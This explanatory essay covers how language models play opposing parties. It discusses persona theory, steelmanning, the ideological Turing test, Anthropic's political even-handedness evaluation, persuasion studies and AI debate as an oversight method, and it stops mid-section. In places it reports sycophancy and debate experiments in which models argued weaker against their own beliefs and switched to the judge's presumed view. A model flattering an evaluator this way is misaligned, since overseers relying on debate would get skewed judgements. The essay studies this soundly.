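# How Faithfully Language Models Simulate the Strongest Version of an Opposing Party

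## What makes a simulated opponent faithful, and what makes it strong

A simulated opponent is a language model that a user has told to speak or act for the other side of a dispute. For example, a campaign manager might ask a chatbot to answer as a voter who dislikes the candidate, a lawyer might ask it to play a hostile judge, and a researcher might paste in a draft and ask it to respond as the harshest reviewer in the field. The opposing party is the real people or institution whose objections the user wants to hear in time to address them.

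Several AI safety methods depend on simulating an opponent. In red-teaming, a person, or now often a model, acts as the adversary of a plan or system to find its weak points. In debate, a proposed way of overseeing AI systems, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. In self-critique, a model criticizes its own draft and then revises it.

A good simulated opponent might say what the real opponent will say, or might make the best case for the opposing view. People tend to ask for both at once. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), a study of how models steer the advice they give, uses a research prompt for the "strongest good-faith argument" for a view, written "as someone who genuinely holds this view". But people who genuinely hold a view often don't give the strongest argument for it, so the two requirements can conflict.

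### How a language model comes to play an opponent

In pre-training, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous number of documents by many authors. Doing this well requires some understanding of people, as well as facts and grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. Continuing the story sensibly requires keeping track of what each of them knows and wants. Similarly, someone who opens an online argument with "as a shop owner on this street" is likely to go on in certain ways, and a model trained on thousands of such posts has learned roughly what those ways are.

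Researchers call such a learned character a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as whatever persists across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. The same person may write formally at work and casually to friends, but they respond consistently to each kind of situation. A model that has learned the persona correctly should therefore be able to simulate how the person would argue in a debate they never had.

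Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the idea into a formula. Let *c* be the conversation so far, *u* the next remark, and *z* the hidden state of the speaker, meaning who they are, what they believe and what they are after. Then

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

The last term is the probability of each kind of speaker, given the conversation. The term before it is the probability of each remark, given that speaker. Multiplying the two and summing over all possible speakers gives the probability of the remark. When the conversation reveals little about who is talking, many speakers remain possible and the remarks vary widely. Each further detail reduces the range of possible speakers.

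Developers then post-train the model to make it helpful, polite and safe. They train it on the lines of a single character, the Assistant, and according to Marks and colleagues, a chatbot's user is mostly talking to that character. They don't claim this account is original and are unsure how complete it is. A persona prompt describes a person or group and tells the model to answer as them instead of as the Assistant: "You are a 58-year-old hardware-shop owner who opposes the closure. Reply as he would."

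A model playing an opponent may not fully leave its default persona. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models answer questions in 275 different roles and recorded the models' internal activity in each. The main direction along which the roles differed ran from ghosts, bards and tricksters at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other, with the default Assistant near the extreme of the second end. "Zealot" was among the five roles least like the default in two of the three models. By this measure, playing a fanatic takes these models further from their default than playing a critical reviewer does. That distance doesn't prove that the imitation is bad, and Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models to the default only loosely. Roles close to the default can also be played unfaithfully. When asked to play a lawyer,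 the models would typically still identify as an AI and offer legal assistance, whereas a simulated opposing counsel needs to argue the other side's case.

There is other evidence that the Assistant is not just another persona the model can adopt. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how certain a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was of each next word as it processed text written under various personas. The model was most certain when it had written the text itself and was in its default character for both writing and reading. Prompting it to adopt a persona such as a pirate or a scientist made it slightly less certain. The pattern was much weaker in the version of the model without post-training.

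Kang and colleagues draw the harsher conclusion that, in terms of their formula, post-training cuts most of the link between the conversation and the speaker's personality, so much the same person answers whatever the prompt describes. They also attribute sycophancy to post-training. This tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or criticism is an obvious handicap in an opponent. To test their view, they had seven open models, each with and without post-training, continue real conversations from five collections. For the post-trained versions, their own sentences were highly predictable and human sentences much less so, while for the versions without post-training the two were about equally predictable. The largest model had 24 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and the test covered conversation in general rather than disputes in particular.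 The results are decent support for the general worry but weaker evidence about how well today's best models argue someone else's case.

Another problem is that a prompt listing only a few traits fits many different people. If the hardware-shop prompt is run twice, one owner may accept a closure on Sundays while the other refuses. Kang and colleagues point out that the description covered both men and each run drew one of them, so this is not a malfunction. They recommend adding any newly revealed trait to the prompt before continuing, or specifying the speaker with a long life story or samples of the person's own speech. If they are right, a user preparing to face a particular councillor would do better to paste in her old speeches than to state her age and party.

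Some researchers need only an advocate for a position, so they don't simulate a particular person. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) assigns the model a side and instructs it, "You are not allowed to abandon your stance." That produces an opponent who never gives way, whereas a real shop owner might drop the matter in exchange for a delivery window before 10 a.m.

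### Fidelity, strength and coverage

Fidelity is how closely a simulated opponent matches what the real opposing party says and does. The easiest part of fidelity to count is coverage, the share of the real party's objections that the simulated opponent also raises. Fidelity also includes the tone of the objections, which one comes first, what the party would accept to drop them, and when it would go from writing letters to hiring a solicitor. Strength is how much force the opponent's arguments have against the user's position.

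A faithful opponent may argue badly, because real people do. They repeat rumours, misread the plan, or rely entirely on a point that a traffic engineer could quickly answer. The online post *On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)* describes a demanding test for anyone who speaks for the other side. They must defend its view at length, before experts, against every argument they themselves would raise, without making the people who hold it look irrational. The post claims that nobody can pass without agreeing that the other side is rational from some perspective. A commenter replies that a person can fail this test and still have understood the view. This seems right, because sometimes the people who hold the view have no answer to those arguments, or would change their minds on hearing them, and an imitator who supplies a good answer then misrepresents them.

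A steelman can be strong without being faithful. It is the strongest case that can be made for a position, even if nobody who holds the position has made it. Rob Bensinger's post *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* quotes the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky's complaint that steelmen of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Bensinger thinks that what a person believes is a question of fact, and that people who are too quick to steelman stop asking it.

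The steelman takes its name from the straw man, a weakened version of an opponent's argument that a speaker refutes in place of the real one. Aikin and Casey (2016), in *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, survey three ways of weakening an opponent's argument. The classic straw man distorts what the opponent said, the weak man picks out the worst argument on the opponent's side, and the hollow man invents an argument outright. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) points out that a weak man can rest on an accurate report. For example, a persona prompt filled with genuine quotations from the weakest letter to the council would produce a weak man.

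Aikin and Casey also describe the "iron man", an opponent's argument that someone has strengthened when they shouldn't have. A council creates one when it answers a polished version of its residents' complaints, and the residents will notice that it hasn't replied to what they said.

### Why a steelman can fail the ideological Turing test

The best-known test of whether someone understands the other side measures how well they can imitate it. In 2011 the economist Paul Krugman told an interviewer that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the reverse. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, doubted this and proposed a test on the economics site Econlib (2011). Caplan would join a chat room with five liberals who hold doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would ask questions for an hour, then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the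 same among five libertarians. Caplan called this an ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's original test, in which a computer tries to pass for human in conversation. Someone passes Caplan's version by stating a view they reject so well that judges can't tell them from a believer.

Caplan described the person as able to state opposing views "as clearly and persuasively as their proponents". The standard is therefore the proponents' own level, however high or low that is. Because the judges vote on who seems out of place, a speaker can also stand out by arguing better than the proponents do.

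Something like this happened to Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor who took up the challenge within days and wrote a defence of liberalism. More readers thought he had failed than succeeded. *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) gives Somin's account of the reasons. He had left out the aggressive rhetoric that many actual liberals use, such as the charge that defenders of the free market are apologists for corporations, and had spent much of the piece answering standard objections in advance. He had written about absolute poverty rather than income inequality, partly because he found the liberal case on poverty much stronger. His liberal was also a utilitarian who accepted mainstream economics, the kind of liberal most like Somin. Nearly all of these choices improve the argument, at least to an outsider, but they also made the author easier to spot. The readers knew beforehand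 that he was a libertarian, so the test was not a clean one. Another reader, who thought the attempt fairly good, noted in *The Atheism/Religion Turing Test* that Somin's "liberal" sometimes seemed more occupied with disputing libertarianism than with making a case of its own. Steelmen tend to have this fault because they are written to challenge one particular listener.

Caplan noticed the same thing when he judged a religious version of the test, run by the blogger Leah Libresco, in which Christians and atheists answered questions both as themselves and as each other. In *Judge the Religious Turing Test* he explained that he had taken dwelling on the problem of evil (why a good God would permit suffering) as a strong sign of a fake atheist. The argument is serious and probably weighs heavily on Christians, but Caplan had rarely heard atheists emphasise it. Impostors choose the argument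 that troubles them. People who actually hold a view emphasise what matters to them, include their grievances, and leave out premises they think are obvious. Judges who share the view recognise these habits even when the argument is mediocre.

Judges also rely on much weaker evidence. Libresco recalls in *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument* that one Catholic easily won while posing as an atheist because many atheist judges thought no Christian could enjoy a certain webcomic. *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes an experiment in which American partisans of both parties passed. People can evidently pass in several ways, and one is to learn the other side's stock phrases. This is easy for a language model because its training data contains so many of them. Bensinger cares only about a version of the test that checks whether someone can correctly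 describe the other side's beliefs and reasoning, not whether they can copy its speech patterns or jargon. Even that version doesn't ensure coverage, since a short statement can sound exactly like a real objector and contain only one objection out of ten.

### A street closure in numbers

Suppose a town plans to close its high street to cars and asks a model to play the residents who will object. The model raises 8 objections. At the public meeting, residents raise 10 distinct objections, including 5 of the model's 8: lost trade, access for disabled drivers, deliveries, slower ambulances, and more traffic on the side streets. The model missed the residents' other 5 objections, and nobody at the meeting raised its remaining 3.

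Coverage is 5 out of 10. Precision, the share of the simulated objections that are real, is 5 out of 8.

Now suppose the objections differ in weight. Six years ago, the town closed another street, called the closure temporary, and never reopened it. Residents' lasting grievance over that closure carries 40% of the opposition's total weight. The model missed this objection because it had no information about the town's history. The other nine objections share the remaining 60% equally, at 6.67% each, so the five that the model found add up to a third of the total weight.

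| Measure | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 5 ÷ 10 | 50% |
| Precision | 5 ÷ 8 | 62.5% |
| Weighted coverage | 5 × (60% ÷ 9) | 33.3% |

If the model had found the broken promise and only four of the lighter objections, plain coverage would still be 50%, but weighted coverage would be 40% plus 26.7%, or two thirds. By weight, the town would have learned twice as much as it would from five lighter objections.

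These numbers depend on judgement calls. An evaluator has to decide whether "this will hurt local business" matches "the bakery's flour arrives at nine and the van can't park", and a generous evaluator will report higher coverage than a strict one. The evaluator also has to choose the weights, which might reflect how many residents name an objection first, or how many would drop their opposition if the town resolved it. The town can't calculate any of these numbers before the meeting, because that requires the real list of objections, which it is trying to predict. In practice, researchers score a simulator on disputes where the real objections are already on record, and users have to hope that the score carries over to their own disputes.

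Kang and colleagues apply a related pair of ideas to whole bodies of text. Recall failure means that the model never produces some of the things humans write, and precision failure means that it produces things humans rarely write. The score they report, MAUVE, runs from 0 to 1 and falls with either failure. Combining the two makes sense for judging a simulator in general, but someone using it for a particular task will usually care more about one than the other.

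A negotiator should look at coverage weighted by what the other side cares about. A town negotiator who has answers on ambulances and parking but not on the broken promise has prepared for a third of the meeting. Precision also matters, since conceding a point that nobody holds gains nothing. A commenter under *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, a reply to Bensinger, makes a similar distinction, saying that imitating the other side's view is most natural when one wants to coordinate with particular people or persuade them, and that steelmanning is better for positions than for people.

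A lawyer defending the closure in court most needs the simulation to cover every objection opposing counsel might raise, each at full strength, regardless of how many residents share it. Opposing counsel may win on a point that few residents care about. Low precision is tolerable, because an afternoon spent preparing for objections that never come up is a smaller loss than a case lost to an objection the lawyer hadn't prepared for.

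Someone who only wants to know whether the closure is a good idea needs a strong simulated opponent and can ignore the other measures. *On the Contrary* defends this use. Its author admits to being unable to pass as a believer in extrasensory perception but doesn't mind, because the author wants to know whether it exists. On this view, someone seeking the truth repairs a faulty criticism before answering it, since the repaired version may expose a real weakness. The post concedes that some people who think they are improving an argument make it worse, and that they should try the ideological Turing test first.

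For this last user, the model's three unmatched objections don't count as errors. One might be that the diverted traffic will pass the primary school at a quarter to nine. If that is true, the plan needs changing, even though none of the residents at the meeting had thought of it.

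## How well models state the best case for the other side

Ilya Somin's readers knew he was a libertarian before they read his defence of liberalism. Ordinary people arguing for the other side do much better than he did when the judges don't know who wrote what, and models can be compared with their results.

### How well people do it

For *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, researchers recruited 902 partisans online in 2019 and asked each to write at least 100 words beginning either "I'm a REPUBLICAN because" or "I'm a DEMOCRAT because". They assigned the openings at random, so about half of the writers had to pretend, and they promised a bonus to anyone who convinced most readers. Another 746 partisans then each read 16 statements, a mix of real and fake from both parties, and could earn up to $4 for telling them apart.

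Democratic and Republican readers did no better than chance at telling genuine statements from fake ones, and they were no better at judging their own party's statements than the other party's. They judged too many statements to be real, and the guesses they felt sure of were no more accurate than the rest. Strong partisans wrote fakes as convincing as those by weak partisans. The fakes also sounded as partisan as the genuine statements, so the writers weren't fooling readers by being vague.

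But a statistical classifier sorted real from fake correctly about 70% of the time, so the imitations did differ from the originals in ways that human readers missed. When the researchers tried GPT-4 as a reader in May 2024, it accepted fakes as real even more readily than people did. The task was also fairly easy, because Americans constantly hear what each party stands for, a hundred words leave little room for mistakes, and nobody could ask the writer a question. One commenter objects that without questions it isn't really a Turing test, which seems fair. The researchers themselves suggest longer statements and live exchanges as harder versions.

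For *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) recruited 600 people, 100 from each side of three disputes in Britain: Brexit, Covid-19 vaccination and veganism. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. The researchers put all the reasons into the first person and removed jibes. Then 1,200 other people, who didn't know which side each writer was on, rated how much they agreed with each reason from 1 to 7.

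An imitated reason passed if people who held the view agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with genuine reasons from their own side. The researchers also tried a fixed standard, which required believers to answer "agree" or "strongly agree". All the ratings below come from people who hold the view being imitated.

| Writers | Writing as | Genuine reasons, mean rating | Imitated reasons, mean rating | Passed, relative standard | Passed, fixed standard |
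|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% | 32% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine supporters | Vaccine opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% | 49% |
| Vaccine opponents | Vaccine supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Leavers | Remainers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% | 46% |
| Remainers | Leavers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% | 44% |

The imitation scores slightly lower than the original in every row, by at most three quarters of a point. Brand and colleagues leave open whether the pass rates are surprisingly high or low. The rates are probably better than they look, because the pass mark is close to the average score for genuine reasons, so many genuine reasons would also fail.

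In the first row, non-vegans were lukewarm about the reasons for not being vegan, and even agreed slightly more with the reasons for being vegan. The researchers rounded each average to the nearest point on the scale, so 4.49 became 4, "neither agree nor disagree". A vegan could therefore pass as a non-vegan by writing reasons that non-vegans neither agreed nor disagreed with. The instructions had asked for reasons a person might give, not for good ones, so the test measures fidelity and doesn't require a strong argument.

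People who often read about a topic, or often discussed it with opponents, were also no more likely to pass, and on veganism they were less likely to pass the fixed standard. Since exposure to the arguments didn't predict the skill in people, the fact that a language model has read more about Brexit than any of these participants doesn't necessarily mean it can speak well for both sides.

People who passed tended to have a kinder view of the other side. On veganism, 70% of those who passed the fixed standard rejected the claim that their opponents are immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. In an experiment with 203 people, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025, *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*) found that arguing the opposite side reduced hostility towards opponents. The effect of a written exercise faded, but the effect of a debate was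 still present about two weeks later. Someone who has a model write the opposing case presumably doesn't get this benefit.

### What Anthropic aims for and what it measures

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says that on political questions its model Claude should provide "the best case for most viewpoints if asked to do so". Anthropic equates this with passing the ideological Turing test, which it takes to mean that each side would "recognize and support" the model's account of its views. This treats strength and fidelity as one requirement, although in Somin's essay the strongest case differed from the faithful one.

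Some of the character traits that Anthropic has trained into its models since early 2024 are in tension with simulating a strong opponent. One reads, "I do not generate rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views". Another has the model answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Both are sensible for an assistant that talks to millions of voters, but a simulated opponent has to take an identifiable side and try to change the user's mind. Anthropic's evaluation only partly shows whether the traits persist when a user asks for an advocate.

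The evaluation works with pairs of prompts. Each pair makes the same kind of request about the same topic from two opposing political positions, for example a request to argue for the Democrats' approach to healthcare and a request to argue for the Republicans'. Anthropic wrote 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, covering nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories and jokes. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then looked at the two answers together and judged three things:

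- *Even-handedness*: whether both answers engage with the request in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence.
- *Opposing perspectives*: whether an answer acknowledges the other side, through caveats or by presenting its views.
- *Refusals*: whether the model declines to help.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, followed by xAI's Grok 4 at 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89% and Meta's Llama 4 at 66%. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 35%. Refusals were rare, ranging from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. The Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts (standing instructions given to a model before a conversation), while Gemini and GPT-5 ran without one, so the conditions weren't identical.

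The even-handedness score compares a model's two answers with each other, not with the best case available for each side. Suppose people who hold the views would rate one model's two essays 3 out of 10 each, and another model's essays 9 and 6. Only the first model is perfectly even-handed, but the second model's worse essay is rated twice as high as either of the first model's. A user preparing for a debate would want the second model whichever side they were on. The evaluation also doesn't show the essays to people who hold either view, so it can't show whether a side would "recognize and support" its own case.

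The same pair of answers can pass with one grader and fail with another. When Anthropic regraded a sample of 250 prompts with GPT-5, it sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but only observed that the issue is complex and that people disagree, without doing what the user had asked. It also passed some pairs in which one side got clearly better evidence and argument. According to the appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, the Claude grader failed such pairs. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, which had the lowest score.

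A high score on the measure of opposing perspectives is a poor reason to choose a model to play an opponent, because the measure rewards acknowledging the other side. A paragraph beginning "however" is a sign of balance in an assistant's answer, but in a speech by the shop owner who opposes the street closure, it is a concession he might never make. Some advocates do strengthen their case by raising the other side's point and rebutting it, but the measure counts the acknowledgement whether or not a rebuttal follows.

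#### How far to trust a model as grader

Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against other models. On even-handedness, it agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models grade more consistently than people, which is true, but graders that agree can still share the same bias.

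*PoliticsBench* (2026) used three models as graders, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They came from different points on the political range of the models tested, but their scores agreed closely. On a scale where positive numbers mean left-leaning, they gave a left-leaning control answer 50.1 on average, a right-leaning one −62.3, and a balanced one 15.5, nearly a third of the way from zero to the left-leaning score. Either the balanced answer leaned slightly left or the graders misplaced the centre, and their agreement doesn't show which.

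Comparisons with human readers are less encouraging. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three people and a panel of models placed the same 100 answers on a left–right scale. Their average scores correlated at 0.626, so the panel's scores account for about 39% of the variation in the human ones. This was a hard test because the researchers drew the answers from the part of their experiment in which the models agreed least with one another, but the panel's scores were still far from interchangeable with human scores.

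In a much larger survey, 10,007 Americans made about 180,000 comparisons between answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Respondents, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all of the models as leaning left. Models did badly when asked to predict which answers people would find biased. The perceived lean is in some tension with even-handedness scores in the nineties, although the two exercises measure different things. The survey covered answers to questions about a topic, whereas most of Anthropic's prompts state a position and ask for help with it, and a model can lean in its own voice and still argue well for both sides.

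The survey also found that telling models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, apparently by making them use more ambivalent words. This is a reasonable remedy for slanted answers, but it would make simulated opponents worse by making them vaguer.

Scores for 2026 models are similar to those for 2025 models. In April, Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its later announcements mostly compare newer models with older ones, reporting that Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing views and that Opus 5 performed comparably to Opus 4.8 on bias and integrity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, still includes a section on political even-handedness. Most leading models have scored within a few points of the maximum since late 2025, so the evaluation can identify a badly lopsided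 model but is no longer much help in determining which good model argues best. If newer models do include opposing views more often in their political answers, users who want a one-sided case may have to ask for it more firmly.

### Partisan role-play against professional persuaders

Persuasion experiments come closer to measuring an argument's strength because they test whether it changes people's views. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run in late 2023 with 4,955 Americans, about half from each party. Participants read short messages on vaccine mandates, on deporting illegal immigrants or on whether US elections are rigged, then rated their support for the position on a 100-point scale. A control group read no message.

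Eight professional political consultants wrote some of the messages. GPT-4 wrote the rest, given either a plain request to persuade or a persona prompt to adopt the language and beliefs of "a partisan American Democrat" or "a partisan American Republican". Every kind of author argued both for and against each position.

Overall, messages from a persona of the reader's own party were not measurably more persuasive in this experiment than plain GPT-4 messages or messages from a persona of the opposite party. There were exceptions on particular issues. The clearest was a claim of rigged elections, which was about 4 points more persuasive when the persona matched the reader's party. The overall result suggests that a user who wants a forceful case, and doesn't need it to sound like a real partisan, might as well ask for one directly.

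GPT-4 was about as persuasive as the consultants on some issues and more persuasive on others. The role-playing version with a matching party was 6.69 points more persuasive than the consultants in arguing that elections are rigged, 4.88 points more in arguing for deportations and 5.94 points more in arguing against vaccine mandates. All three are positions of the American right. On the three opposite positions, the differences were under 2 points and could be due to chance.

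The consultants were all Democrats, because the researchers had trouble recruiting conservatives. So on the right-leaning messages, GPT-4 beat people who were arguing against their own side. The consultants don't seem to have put less effort into these messages, which were as long as their others, but Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the consultants may have been worse at writing what they didn't believe. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 made the conservative case better than professional Democrats did, but the researchers didn't compare it with professional conservatives. On the left-leaning messages, where the consultants were presumably writing what they believed, GPT-4 did about as well as they did.

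That is decent evidence for strength, and from a model that is now three years behind. The consultants may have been below their best, because they usually work in groups over weeks and rarely write ten-sentence messages. Stanford (2025) also reports research in which AI-written political messages persuaded people about as well as human ones. The readers were more open to opposing views when they believed an AI had written them, because they thought of AI as more objective. Rehearsing with a simulated opponent may therefore not prepare someone for a real one, since an objection that sounds reasonable from a chatbot may sound like an attack from a councillor.

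The same experiment offers only weak evidence about how faithfully GPT-4 simulates partisans. Participants guessed the party of the role-playing model correctly only 46% of the time, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have captured what partisans believe. But the prompt told the model to avoid party cues and made each persona argue both sides of every issue. In half of the messages, a "Republican" might therefore defend vaccine mandates, or a "Democrat" might claim that elections are rigged. Partisans are recognisable mostly by their usual opinions, so a reader who reasonably inferred the party from one of these messages would have guessed wrong.

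### Arguing against a measured belief

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (October 2025), María Victoria Carro and colleagues tested whether a model that leans towards one answer argues worse for the other. The debaters were forbidden to abandon their stance. Debate as a method of oversight assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, and earlier experiments had treated any debater assigned the wrong answer as a liar. Carro and colleagues objected that a liar also has to disbelieve what they are saying, so they set out to measure what each model believed before the debates began.

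The researchers started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, and 50 were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and took each model's most frequent answer as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any model changed its answer, which left 145. "Belief" here means only a stable answer, and the researchers themselves call the method relatively weak.

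The four models then debated one another in every pairing, with three turns each of about 200 words. In the main version, both debaters wrote at the same time, and each model argued both sides of every question. The researchers swapped the order of the arguments before showing them to the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model that picked the winner.

All four models persuaded the judge more often when they defended what they had been found to believe. The researchers expressed this as Elo ratings, a chess system in which a player's rating rises with each win. o3 was the strongest debater overall, and it and Claude Sonnet 4 gained substantially from arguing their own side. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost heavily when they argued the other side. The advantage also appeared in consultancy, where one model argues to the judge unopposed.

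Next, the researchers had GPT-5-chat make blind pairwise comparisons between arguments a model had written for its own belief and arguments the same model had written against that belief on the same question. This time, GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant for all four models. Those arguments also tended to include more evidence and examples, and contained more attacks on the opposing position.

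The models wrote better arguments for positions they didn't hold, but lost with them. Carro and colleagues suggest that this resembles human lying. Lying takes effort, liars tend to tell longer and more elaborate stories, and elaboration can look like quality. The researchers doubt how far the comparison holds for machines, with good reason, since the experiment doesn't show that arguing one side takes a model more effort than arguing the other.

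Part of the conflict may come from using different graders for different tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku read whole debates and decided which answer was right, while GPT-5-chat compared single arguments on qualities like clarity. A grader can easily find one side's argument clearer and still decide that the other side is right.

The judge's beliefs, rather than the debaters', could also explain why models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. When two debaters disagree about a question, either both argue for the side they believe or both argue for the side they don't, so neither has an advantage. The extra persuasiveness therefore has to come from questions on which they agree, where one of them must argue against its belief. If both think a doctor should tell a patient the truth, for example, one has to defend lying. The judge is another model trained on similar text, so it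 probably agrees with the debaters, and the side they both believe may win because the judge already believed it.

The results give this some support. In the main debates, the judge picked the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were arguing and whichever side each had. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's own beliefs played a substantial role. Discarding every question on which a model wavered may have added to the problem, since the remaining questions are likely to be those with one obviously more attractive answer. Having each model argue both sides prevents one model from gaining an advantage by getting the easier side more often. But if the models nearly always believe the easier side, this design can't separate the effect of believing a side from the effect of having the easier one.

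This would also explain the quality ratings. Someone defending the popular answer can simply state it, but someone defending the unpopular one has to give evidence and criticize the other side's reasoning, which is roughly what GPT-5-chat found in the arguments it preferred. The models would then have argued more thoroughly for the weaker side and still lost.

This is a conjecture, but the existing debates could partly test it. On questions that divide the models, one model defends an answer it believes and another defends the same answer without believing it. Comparing the two would hold the side fixed and vary only the belief. Human judges would also help, particularly if they were split on the question. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) notes that most research has examined whether models can write persuasive text, and much less has examined whether the same arguments change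 the minds of models and people.

When the researchers described the judge as a person likely to disagree with the model, the models often chose to defend the judge's belief instead of their own. They rarely did so when given no description of the judge. When the debaters took turns instead of writing at the same time, the second speaker won far more often than chance in every pairing but one. If a user asks for the case in favour and then for a case against that answers it, any difference in their apparent strength may therefore reflect the order of the requests.

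The quality ratings are encouraging for simulated opponents. They suggest that a model told to argue for a view it wouldn't give as its own does not produce visibly shoddy arguments, at least as judged by another model. The persuasion result is harder to apply because it was measured on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and users may respond differently. If belief itself does affect persuasiveness, users whose views match the model's will get a less persuasive opponent, and they are the least likely to notice what is missing.

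### The test nobody seems to have run

Anthropic names the ideological Turing test as its aim, but no one appears to have published one of a current model with believers as judges. Several experiments come close.

In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały tested whether models can apply a political theory to a case nobody has written about. They described a world of flat, sentient shapes in which those with fewer angles get onto the Highest Council more easily, and no shape chooses its angles. They asked seven models, most of them among the leading ones in December 2024, how John Rawls and Robert Nozick would make that world just. Rawls, an egalitarian, allowed inequalities only if they most benefit the worst off. Nozick, a libertarian, accepted any inequality that arises without violating someone's rights. A model can't answer by repeating stock phrases, so this tests understanding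 better than asking for a hundred words on party loyalty. One model's answers were sophisticated, while others were confused or generic. But Asghari and Biały marked the answers themselves, as they would mark students' essays. Experts can judge whether an answer follows from Nozick's principles, but only libertarians can say whether they would be glad to have written it.

Other recent studies have kept to Turing's original question of whether a machine can pass for a human. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a model played 36 games in Finnish against judges who could draw on local culture to expose it. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people who read justifications for moral choices could tell better than chance whether a person or a model had written them, though they were right less than 75% of the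 time. Neither test measures how well a model can speak for a Leaver, which it might do very well while still sounding like a machine.

The missing experiment would be cheap to run because Brand and colleagues have published their arguments and ratings. A researcher could have current models write reasons for the same six positions, mix them with the human ones, and ask people who hold each view how far they agree. Asking them which reason they would put to an opponent would measure strength separately from fidelity. A harder test would let believers question the model for an hour, as Caplan proposed for himself and Krugman. The human scores can serve as benchmarks. A model writing as a vaccine opponent would need to average above 5.00 to outdo vaccine supporters at the same task, and 5.57 to match actual vaccine opponents.

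## Whether personas exaggerate the people they represent

A model that writes good reasons for refusing a vaccine may still give a poor picture of the people who refuse it, most of whom also hold opinions that their refusal doesn't predict. Researchers have mostly studied this with surveys, giving a model a real respondent's description and comparing its answers with that person's, and the early results were encouraging.

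### The case for silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 first-person descriptions of thousands of real Americans, including their race, age, ideology and party. They called the simulated respondents a silicon sample. They hoped to find algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model match those in groups of people. They set four conditions for it: readers can't tell the model's text from human text, they can infer who is supposed to be speaking, the text follows naturally from the description, and its patterns (who votes for whom, which opinions go together) match human ones.

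In one experiment, people and GPT-3 each listed four words describing Democrats or Republicans. Nearly 2,900 readers then judged the lists without knowing their source. They thought 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's were written by people, and rated about 40% of each as extreme. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's. If GPT-3 had exaggerated its partisans, readers should have guessed the party correctly more often for its lists than for the human ones.

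GPT-3 also predicted how the people described had voted in three presidential elections, and was right for 85% to 89% of them. The descriptions included the person's party, which is enough to predict most votes. GPT-3 was right for 97% of strong partisans, but for 53% to 62% of independents who lean towards neither party, which is not much better than chance. Argyle and colleagues cautioned that algorithmic fidelity doesn't mean a model can simulate a specific individual.

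### What a matching average can hide

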